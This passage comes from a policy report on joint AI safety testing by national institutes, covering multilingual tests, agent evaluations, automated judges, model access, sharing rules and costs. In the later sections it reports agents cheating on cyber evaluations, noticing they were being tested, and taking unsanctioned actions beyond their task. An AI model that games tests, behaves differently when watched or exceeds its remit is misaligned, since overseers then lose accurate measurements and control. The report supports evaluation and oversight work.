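In the pilot, the three lead institutes ran three existing tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The American institute ran one of them, a general-knowledge test, in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan and colleagues. The pilot report names only the three leads, so outsiders cannot tell what the other seven members contributed.

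The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Japan's institute translated the test prompts, and Singapore's ran more than 6,000 translated prompts across all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. A language model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, and some answers carried a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The UK led a separate strand on cyber skills, for which France supplied a test of its own.

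Some outside researchers took part through their governments. Australia drew on five research organisations, including the Gradient Institute and an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise was the largest. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a set of about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools, which the institutes used to test two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. Safeguards worked slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or kind of risk.

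In the cyber strand, British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a shared temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each team then varied different settings to see how much the results changed.

The highest pass rates in the earlier language exercise were about 99%, far above the July figure. The two results can't show a trend over the five months between them, because the July exercise tested agents instead of chatbots, with different models, topics and amounts of data. UK AISI treats the gap as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe, which is plausible. Its account identifies the models only as A to F, so outside researchers cannot retest the same ones later.

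Technical faults affected the scores too. In the cyber strand, both models ran into bugs in their virtual machines (the simulated computers they worked on) during 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. In the other strand, the automated judges often disagreed with human reviewers.

Public accounts differ even on who led the exercise. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader, while UK AISI and Adan and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK.

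The second exercise followed the first by about three months, and the third came five months later. By October 2026, fifteen months after the third, Adan and colleagues had found no fourth. The Network changed its name and mandate after the San Diego meeting of December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Members then put their joint effort into guidance on how to test, which probably explains why the exercises stopped. The gap of about five months between the second and third exercises is modest evidence that the institutes could manage two rounds a year, but neither exercise covered many models or required access to an unreleased one.

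### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues examined how much control each institute had. They made one record for each institute in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Three researchers coded the cases independently and resolved disagreements by discussion.

Their central distinction is between authority over design and authority over infrastructure. An institute has design authority if it decides what counts as harm, which tasks to set, or how to score the answers. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the computing power, data, funding and model access the tests need. Writing new tasks gives an institute some design authority, but less than setting the rules for scoring everyone's tasks.

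Every institute that led an exercise, or one of its strands, also ran the models. Among the other institutes with a recorded role, one of seven ran models in February 2025 and four of seven in July. So the work was spreading to more members when the exercises stopped, though the totals for all three exercises don't show this.

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenya's part in the design grew between exercises. In February its institute annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. For the July exercise it built ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks in July. But Singapore ran and scored Kenya's tasks, using its own platform and framework. Canada's institute had a similar role, translating and annotating Cantonese and Farsi, so national income alone cannot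 explain who ran the models.

Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot report names only its leads, and published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Kenya or Canada could have run models without any report mentioning it, or could have chosen to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and plan to interview participants to find out.

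There is also a good technical case for letting one institute run everything. Because Singapore tested all ten languages on one platform, differences between institutes' set-ups could not distort the comparison between languages. If ten institutes each ran every test, they would spend far more and introduce new errors. But a fault in a single platform could affect every result, and institutes that receive only the outputs would struggle to detect it. In a joint round, one institute could run each test and another could rerun a random tenth of it, with all members taking turns at the reruns. This would catch many faults and give every institute practice in running models.

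Anyone could download the models used in the language tests, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, so company permission was not the obstacle. Gemma 2 27B is small enough to run on one high-end graphics card. To run it, Kenya's institute would have needed a computer, staff time and the other members' agreement. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and two of them suggest that hardware is not always the main barrier. A South African team without dedicated funding tested language models on university computers and paid cloud services, and controlled its own design and publication. In a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, researchers in Barcelona used a single standard graphics card, but the African hospitals had no recorded part in the design or analysis. Testing agents on long cyber tasks would require much more computing power than either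 project used.

Adan and colleagues propose conditions for fairer joint testing. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and would get computing power and model access directly. Written terms would last several years. Organisers would check automated judges separately in each language, and participants could publish on their own and keep using the tools they helped build. On the public record, Kenya's role in July 2025 did not fully meet any of these conditions. The same conditions would suit a university or non-profit that joined a round, because a group that supplies test questions but cannot rerun the test has no way to challenge the published score.

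### What testers have to keep the same

In July, the Network (NAAIMES) completed *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Universities and non-profits can therefore follow the same advice as government institutes.

Under the guidance, testers should always score answers the same way for every model, but they may sometimes vary prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. For a series over time, it is probably best to report two scores for each model: one with a common set-up that stays the same from round to round, and one with the best set-up testers can find for that model.

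The table below combines the Network's advice with problems from the three exercises.

| What to control | How it can distort a comparison | What a joint round could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Providers may run the same model in weaker forms | Record both, and investigate scores far from the developer's own |
| Prompts | Wording may favour one model | Keep one common prompt in every round |
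| Tools and test environment | Bugs block a route to the solution | Confirm that each task is solvable, and read failed runs |
| Attempts and token limits | More attempts or tokens can raise the score | Use the same numbers and the same way of combining attempts |
| Scoring | Judges apply different standards | Use one rubric and one judge, with human checks on a sample |
| Language | Translation can change a task or a tool's name | Have native speakers check both the translation and the scores |

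The way testers combine attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task at each independent attempt. Its average score is 30%, however many attempts testers make. If they count the task as solved when at least one of k attempts succeeds, the expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, its expected score is 30% with one attempt, 83% if testers count any success in five attempts, and 97% if they count any success in ten. If testers instead require success in most of five attempts, the expected score is only 16%. Two institutes could therefore publish scores of 97% and 16% for the same model without either making a mistake.

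Some settings, such as the token cap, also need to change over time. In the July 2025 exercise, doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned at the time that more capable models might behave differently, and its later tests found that a cap of 50 million made the measured trend much steeper. Keeping the 2025 cap would have made the series consistent but missed much of newer models' progress. Testers should raise the cap when models do better with a higher one, and run both the old and new caps in the round when they switch.

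Testers who adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model can also end up tuning them to the particular questions in the test. The guidance recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the reported score, which leaves few scored questions in a small test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of ISED, the country's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. If testers had kept only 25 questions for the final score, 21 correct answers would give an interval of about 65% to 94%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true scores of 83% and 87%, testers would need about 1,250 questions for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered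 the same ones. In joint rounds, testers could avoid much of this loss of precision by tuning on old questions that are no longer used for scoring.

The guidance also describes preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods and goals before they collect data, as best practice. Researchers would do this in the first three weeks of the illustrative calendar.

The guidance omits much of what a risk monitor would most need: tests of agents, tests of safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also apply to agents, though until the Network completes its planned guidance on agents, members have common rules for question-and-answer tests but not for the simulated attacks that the UK and American institutes now rely on.

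### Access to unreleased models

UK AISI temporarily lost early access to leading American models in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test the companies' new models either.

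The reason emerged two days after the launches, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That concern is legitimate, because a model that can break into networks also endangers its own country's networks. It justifies letting American agencies test first, but not delaying a close ally's tests indefinitely.

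The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the real gap lasted at least a month. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release, so access did resume in practice.

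A delay like this would seriously disrupt a joint round. The illustrative six-month calendar allowed four weeks for getting access to models, and 17 days is more than half of that. The longer gap for Mythos 5.1 would have used up all four weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving UK AISI the power to demand models would require legislation. Even then, an American company could face a British order that conflicts with a request from its own government.

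If Britain can lose access this way, members with weaker ties to Washington are unlikely to get better terms. Equal access to unreleased American models is therefore unrealistic for now. The Network could instead ask for a written rule that gives US agencies a fixed head start, perhaps two weeks, after which companies may admit other institutes. Joint rounds could also limit their shared tests to models already on sale. Every institute could then test the public version, though it would still need the developer's consent to test a closed model with its safeguards switched off.

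Two days after the report of the American reversal, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and test methods, but on joint testing it commits the two countries only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their 2024 partnership was more concrete. The British institute was to share its priority access to a national computing facility with its Canadian counterpart for joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. This could help an institute that needs computing power but has no recorded model runs, and the UK or another well-equipped member could offer Kenya the same terms. But the lender would still control the computing unless the agreement guaranteed access for several years.

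### What institutes can share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how the British and American institutes should decide what to share with other Network members. They would first ask whether sharing would build trust, agreement or testing capacity, then whether the information belongs to a company and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse existing systems. They would share low-risk information by default, judge unclear cases one by one, and keep the most sensitive material out of the Network, though they might pass it to one trusted ally.

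Thurnherr puts test standards, testing software and definitions of an incident in the low-risk group. Detailed test methods and the results for released models need case-by-case decisions. Access to unreleased models and pre-release test results belong with the most sensitive material, because a leak could help rival companies or states, and companies might stop cooperating. The framework is tentative, and Thurnherr expects it to need frequent revision.

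Test results become easier to share once a model is public. Release tests are most useful before the launch, but that is also when an institute has the most reason to keep its findings from other countries. By the time a six-monthly report came out, most of the models in it would have been on sale for weeks or months. Scheduled rounds are therefore a better basis than pre-release tests for sharing results among ten governments, even though their findings arrive later.

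Canada's institute recommends sharing different information with different audiences. It says the public should get a test's purpose, method, settings, margins of error and any conflicts of interest. Testers should withhold dangerous questions, working jailbreaks and enough of each test set to stop developers from training on it. If a test set is secret, they can still publish how they built and checked it, along with harmless invented examples. The institute would let testers send jailbreak methods securely to the developer and to government bodies such as Network members. This is more permissive than Thurnherr's advice, which is to decide case by case whether to share methods for drawing out dangerous abilities.

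Taken together, the two approaches suggest the following division for a joint round:

| Information | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| Test standards, software and incident definitions | Everyone |
| Scores for released models, with settings and margins of error | Everyone |
| Private test questions that are not dangerous | Network institutes and vetted outside evaluators |
| Jailbreaks and dangerous test questions | The developer, and vetted testers who need them |
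| Results from before release | The institute that tested the model, its government and the developer, unless they agree to share more widely |
| Trained parameters of closed models and company secrets | Nobody beyond those whom the developer authorises |

Outside evaluators could see more than the public does, because the Canadian post includes independent oversight bodies among the "trusted actors" who may receive sensitive details. The Network would need to publish the criteria for admitting evaluators, because governments could otherwise admit only groups that rarely criticise them.

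Sharing through security alliances would make access less equal. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to it. The other six are France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the EU and Singapore, which has helped lead every joint exercise. Allies have good reasons to use channels they already trust, but if the most important findings circulate only there, these six members would be endorsing joint conclusions without seeing all the evidence. The public report should at least state which findings rest on evidence that some members have not seen.

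Sharing also has a scientific drawback. Thurnherr warns that institutes that avoid all duplication could end up in a "monoculture", with every member relying on the same methods. If all ten institutes used the same flawed test, their agreement would create false confidence. A joint round should therefore leave each institute some time to test the same risks in its own way.

### Countries outside the Network

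India is not a member of the Network, but the July 2025 exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. The pilot reported results in Yoruba and Swahili with no documented African role in the analysis. Tests like these can reveal that a model performs badly in a language, but people who speak the language elsewhere may not know which frauds or dangerous requests are common where most of its speakers live. Kenya's fraud tasks are an example of what local testers can add. The organizers of a round could invite universities in other countries to write and run one set of tasks each, without waiting for their governments to create an institute or join the Network.

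Including China would bring larger benefits and greater difficulties. Some of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which the Network cannot question as easily as American ones. Chinese researchers have shown interest. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, calls for coordinated evaluations and joint checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. But it describes its conclusions as scholarly assessments that represent no country's position, so it is not an official Chinese offer to take part.

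Full membership seems unlikely while the United States hesitates to share unreleased models even with Britain. Much of the material in Thurnherr's framework is sensitive because a rival state might use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could act as an honest broker in technical work because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. That might help with general methods, but the institute depends on American companies for its early access and might put that access at risk by working closely with a Chinese counterpart on dangerous capabilities.

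Parallel testing is a more realistic option. The Network and a Chinese institute could publish the same list of harmless tests, run them separately on the same open-weight models, and release their scores on the same day. Both sides could use Inspect, the British institute's testing software, because it is open source. If their scores for Kimi K3 differed, they could compare settings and records without revealing secrets. Fraud and data leaks would be sensible first subjects, since the Network has already tested for them and the tasks reveal little that would help anyone build a weapon.

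This arrangement would leave large gaps. It could not cover biological weapons or advanced hacking in any detail, and the Chinese side would have to rely on the Network's scores for unreleased American models. But the two sides would learn whether they can reproduce each other's results, which they would need to know before relying on a shared measurement of anything more dangerous.

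## How much of the work automation can do

Twice a year, the institutes in a joint round would have to find new AI systems, decide which ones deserve attention, test them, score the results, sort incidents and write a report. Software already runs most of the tests and does a first review of the results. It is less reliable at interpreting them, and it cannot replace the volunteers in an uplift study.

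| Task | What software can do now | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new systems | Search public sources for known kinds of tools or posts | Define the search, and look for systems whose makers publish little |
| Triage | Discard most irrelevant items | Review the rest, and test how much the software misses |
| Running tests | Run question sets and agent tasks, and save full records | Build and translate tasks, repair faulty ones, supervise risky runs |
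| Scoring | Score clear-cut answers, and search records for faults | Settle borderline cases, and rescore a sample in each language |
| Sorting incidents | Group and rank reports | Confirm serious cases, and decide what counts as one incident |
| Drafting reports | Calculate scores and fill in tables | Interpret changes, and decide what to withhold |
| Uplift studies | Log chats and measure some samples | Almost everything else |

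### Finding new systems and choosing which to review

RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory (RIO) would automate much of the first two tasks for biological tools. It would search the web for new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field would then read each tool's technical description, do a preliminary risk assessment and rank the tool for expert review. Experts would assess what the tool can do, how easily people can get it and how someone might misuse it. Officials with access to RIO's restricted dashboards would get early alerts about worrying capabilities and could see whether risky tools were concentrated in particular sectors or countries.

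RAND also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans and receive a risk estimate with suggested safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate, which is wise, because a developer could keep adjusting the answers until the estimate looked acceptable. The calculator could still help a monitor if developers agreed to share their entries, which might include details missing from their papers.

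Most of this is still a plan. RAND describes the observatory as under development and says that automated search and triage will come "eventually", without giving a date or any accuracy figures. Only the expert scoring has been used before, in the Global Risk Index. The Loss of Control Observatory has shown that a similar series of filters can handle millions of social media posts, but a technical paper about a protein-design tool is harder to judge than a complaint about a chatbot.

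How useful such a screen would be depends on two error rates. Suppose a search returns 10,000 items, of which 50 matter. The screen catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950. The number of items that reach the experts is

0.90 × 50 + 0.05 × 9,950 = 45 + 497.5 ≈ 543

Only 45 of the 543 flagged items matter, or about one in twelve, and the screen misses 5 others that do. False alarms outnumber real cases because so few of the original items mattered. At half an hour per item, the experts would still need only about 270 hours instead of 5,000.

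If the developers cut the screen's false alarms to 1%, experts would receive about 145 items, but the screen would still miss the same 5. If they loosened it to catch 49 of the 50 and false alarms rose to 15%, experts would receive about 1,540 items, almost three times as many as at the original setting, to find four more of the 50. The extra reading would be worthwhile if those four were tools that could help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they were minor complaints about chatbots.

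Misses are hard to detect afterwards. If experts reread a random 500 of the 9,457 discarded items, they would have a 24% chance of finding at least one of the five missed items. A better check is to mix in items that experts already know to be important. If the screen caught 45 of 50 such items, its true catch rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. But known items resemble dangers that experts have already thought of, so the screen may do worse on a new kind of tool.

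There are also so few biological tools that automation may save less labour than it seems. The Global Risk Index started from 1,131 tools. If 13 of them mattered, the same screen would pass about 68 to the experts and miss one. The index team shortened the list without any such screen. The main benefit of automation for RIO would therefore be speed, because experts could look at a risky tool within days of its release instead of waiting for the next survey.

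### Running tests and reading the records

Once a test exists, software can run it hundreds of times with little supervision and determine when to stop. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where a model's score is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. In a joint round, institutes would have to agree on the stopping rule in advance, as they would on the token cap.

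Preparing the tests takes much more human work. For the fraud and data-leak part of the Network's third joint exercise, institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 software tools into each of eight languages. Most institutes began with machine translation, and native speakers then checked the results (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Translating the tools was the hard part, because if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Reviewers caught many of these errors but could not test every translated function.

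A pass rate also does not show why an agent passed or failed. The explanation is in the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages and actions, but AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each the length of dozens of pages. Researchers at the institute analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. An agent that refuses a hacking task may still be able to do it, so scoring the refusal as a failure could understate its capability.

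Evaluators now use language models to search transcripts for such problems. CAISI used them to look for cheating because its staff could not have read every transcript from all the models and tests they had run. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a widely used tool for these searches, can detect refusals, badly configured test environments and signs that a model has recognised a test. It also lets evaluators compare its findings with examples that people have labelled.

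These searches work well for triage, and a round of any size would need them, but like any screen they miss some cases and wrongly flag others. There is no standard method yet, so two institutes could search the same transcripts and report different amounts of cheating. In a joint round, every institute would need to give the software the same instructions and check it against the same set of labelled transcripts.

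### How far to trust automated judges

The third joint exercise is the best evidence on how automated judges perform across countries. Singapore's institute had two language models score the agents' transcripts. One was a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model whose developer claimed support only for English. People from the participating institutes then scored the same transcripts using a sheet that did not contain the models' answers.

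The larger judge disagreed with the human scorers on about 23% of tasks on average, and the smaller one on about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one. Both were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. UK AISI concluded that judges can indicate a direction but "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators" for this kind of work.

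Seah and colleagues describe several kinds of mistake by automated judges. In one task, the user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. Human scorers recognised the request as malicious, but the judges classified it as harmless. In another task, an agent began doing something harmful, then paused to ask a question. Human scorers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. In another case, a judge recorded that the agent had started the task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

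In most languages the judges were too lenient, which matters more for monitoring than how often they disagreed with human scorers. The human scorers gave one of the two agents an average pass rate of about 46%. A judge that disagreed with them on 23% of tasks would report 69% if all its mistakes were lenient, but 46% if its mistakes were evenly balanced. A change of judge between rounds could therefore look like a change in safety. Correcting every language by the same amount would not solve this, because in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the human scorers.

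Some of the disagreement came from the human scorers and the judges' instructions. Human scorers sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some were readier than others to mark a case as impossible to score, an option the judges did not have. France's institute also noticed that the instructions asked the judges to work out whether each task was malicious, although the organisers already knew, so it tried a version that supplied the answer. This easy change would remove one common source of error, and any future round should adopt it.

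Newer evidence is more encouraging for Hindi but not for Telugu. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models act differently when tested in Indian languages, used an open-weight model to judge whether answers were refusals. Native speakers agreed with 95.6% of the Hindi labels they checked, but only 78.8% of the Telugu ones. In all 68 Telugu errors, the judge recorded a refusal but the reviewer thought the model had complied.

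A second automated judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the first on 93.9% of a larger Telugu sample. A monitor that checked one model's scores only against another's would therefore have found no problem in Telugu. The two judges may have made the same errors, though the samples differed and the native speakers checked only 320 labels in each language. Those labels covered 16 prompts, and four of the prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 errors. On the other twelve, the native speakers agreed with the first judge about 91% of the time.

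These figures do not show that judges have improved since the joint exercise. Deciding whether a single answer is a refusal is much easier than judging a long series of actions by an agent. The native speakers also saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The joint exercise avoided this by keeping the judges' answers separate, and a monitoring round should do the same.

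The practical solution is to have a judge score every transcript and people rescore a random sample. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 2,000 transcripts in one language. Native speakers rescore 200 of them, and their pass rate is 12 percentage points lower than the judge's on the same 200. The corrected pass rate for all 2,000 is then 48%. If the people and the judge disagreed on a fifth of the sample, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so the institutes could detect a large change between rounds but not a small one. Across nine languages, they would need 1,800 human scores for each agent instead of 18,000.

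### Sorting incidents and drafting reports

Software can group similar incident reports and put the most serious first, but people have to decide what counts as one incident. After agents went beyond their task in UK AISI's July test, the institute combined automated searches of the transcripts with expert analysis and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. A monitor could reasonably record 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident, and the trend it reported would depend on that choice. Once people have agreed on a counting rule, software can apply it consistently.

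There is little published evidence on how well language models draft risk reports, but the simpler parts are safe to automate. In the third joint exercise, for example, Singapore's institute gave the others calculators that computed scores the same way for every language. A language model could probably also describe the test settings and list which scores had changed since the last round.

Explaining a change is riskier to automate, because a model that drafts the sentence "safeguards improved" may have overlooked a new judge, an easier set of tasks or a fault in the test environment. Analysts should write the conclusions themselves and link each one to the scores and transcripts behind it, so that reviewers can check them. People also have to decide what to leave out of the public report.

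### Why uplift studies still depend on people

An uplift study measures how much AI helps people, so software cannot replace the participants. If a language model played the part of a novice, the study would measure how well one model instructs another.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was the largest public laboratory trial of its kind when it was published. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters that block dangerous answers.

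For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts without technical instruction. They attempted five tasks, including growing cells, that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users were somewhat more successful at growing cells (69% against 55%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

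The result is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also cannot show how much current models would help novices, or how much the 2025 models would have helped people with more practice using them.

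The trial illustrates why this work is hard to automate. The team had to find inexperienced people who were free for eight weeks, get approval from an ethics board, and train everyone in laboratory safety. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, or roughly 22,600 hours of work in total. Cells take days to grow however fast the software is, and two coordinators had to collect the physical samples so that everyone else would not know who was in which group.

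Automation helped with parts of the trial. Software logged the participants' chats and searches, and machines counted cells and sequenced DNA. But OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was still running. The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and that delay alone was nearly as long as a monitoring cycle.

People also notice things that logs do not record. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. During its design, an AI system often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The instruction would have looked plausible in a transcript to anyone who had not seen the equipment. In the study itself, four of the five participants with AI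 finished a three-day task within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it, but with ten participants this difference means very little.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such small numbers. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that people and laboratories vary too much for formal statistical tests to make sense, and recommend detailed observation of where AI helps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. A monitor needs studies this large to compare one year with another. Observation is still worth including because it can explain why the results changed.

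Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid repeating a full trial for every model. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and would estimate it from a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight calculated from earlier trials. A monitor would then run human trials as spot checks or when the estimate crossed a danger threshold. The formula needs results from many comparable trials, which do not exist yet. The 2025 trial is another reason for caution, because its models did very well on biology benchmarks but U for the main measure was only about 0.8. For now, such estimates could help the monitor decide when to begin a new trial, but the monitor should not report them as measured uplift.

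### Running automated tests safely

Automated tests rely on a model behaving the same way under test as it does in use, and it may not. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues noted at least seven cases in English, across the two agents, in which an agent remarked that it was in a simulation. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. More realistic tasks reduce this problem, but evaluators cannot rule it out, which is another reason to compare test results with evidence from ordinary use.

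Test agents have also acted outside their remit, as in UK AISI's July incident. Nothing was monitoring the test itself for this kind of behaviour. The investigators found that the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reassessed it quickly enough as models improved. Automation makes an outdated decision like this more dangerous, because the software applies it to every run.

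The safeguards that UK AISI then added work as follows:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the test networks have more precise controls on what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring built for the purpose watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task and limit the possible harm in advance. They also check that the task is correctly described and that an agent can solve it in the intended way.

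UK AISI says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported this work. The institute also began auditing older tests for similar behaviour and planned to have METR review the incident independently. In its later analysis, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, applies much the same principle. It warns testers not to rely only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. It advises them to give agents limited permissions and temporary credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. People therefore have to be available while risky tests run, even if the software can run them without help.

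Outside evaluators will probably face similar conditions. After agents exceeded their remit in a separate test by the security company Irregular, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, CyberScoop reported. Members of a joint round could avoid negotiating these points one by one if they agreed on common controls and showed them to every developer.

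Tighter controls may also affect the scores. An agent without open internet access may solve fewer hacking tasks than it did with access, and rerunning the old set-up just to preserve the series would be hard to justify. The institutes should instead retest a few older models under the new controls and openly report the break in the series. They should also review every permission at the start of each round, because the models will have become more capable in the six months since the last review.

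## What a monitoring cycle would cost

Few people have published an estimate of what monitoring frontier AI would cost. The main estimate, from Bollinger and colleagues, is for the permanent outside monitor they propose rather than a joint six-month cycle. They suggest $50 million over two to three years, which is about $17 million to $25 million a year, or $8 million to $12.5 million every six months. A budget for joint rounds, based on measured prices and many assumptions, comes to between $7 million and $39 million a year, with staff as the largest item.

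The $50 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bollinger and colleagues justify it by saying that comparable safety organisations grew to about this size, and they do not break it down into salaries, computing and security. Their monitor would mostly search public information, so the sum does not cover two rounds of model testing a year. It covers a start-up period, and running costs after that could be higher or lower. It also excludes some computing power and model access that they expect AI companies to contribute in kind.

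### What the institutes already spend

UK AISI has much more money than its American counterpart. Its parent department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and standards work, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent that evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the planned £60 million is about $80 million.

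CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urges Congress to fund the agency fully, gives the same amounts. NIST puts CAISI's current budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and has asked for $28 million in 2027, although the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

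For the EU, staff numbers are more informative than spending figures. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July 2025 the office also invited bids for €9 million of outside work on the risks of general-purpose models (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

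None of these figures separates testing from other work. UK AISI also advises policymakers, does its own research and has awarded more than £15 million in grants. CAISI works on standards, and the AI Office enforces a law. If testing took between a quarter and a half of UK AISI's planned £60 million, it would cost about $20 million to $40 million a year, but the true share could lie outside that range.

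### What it costs to run the models

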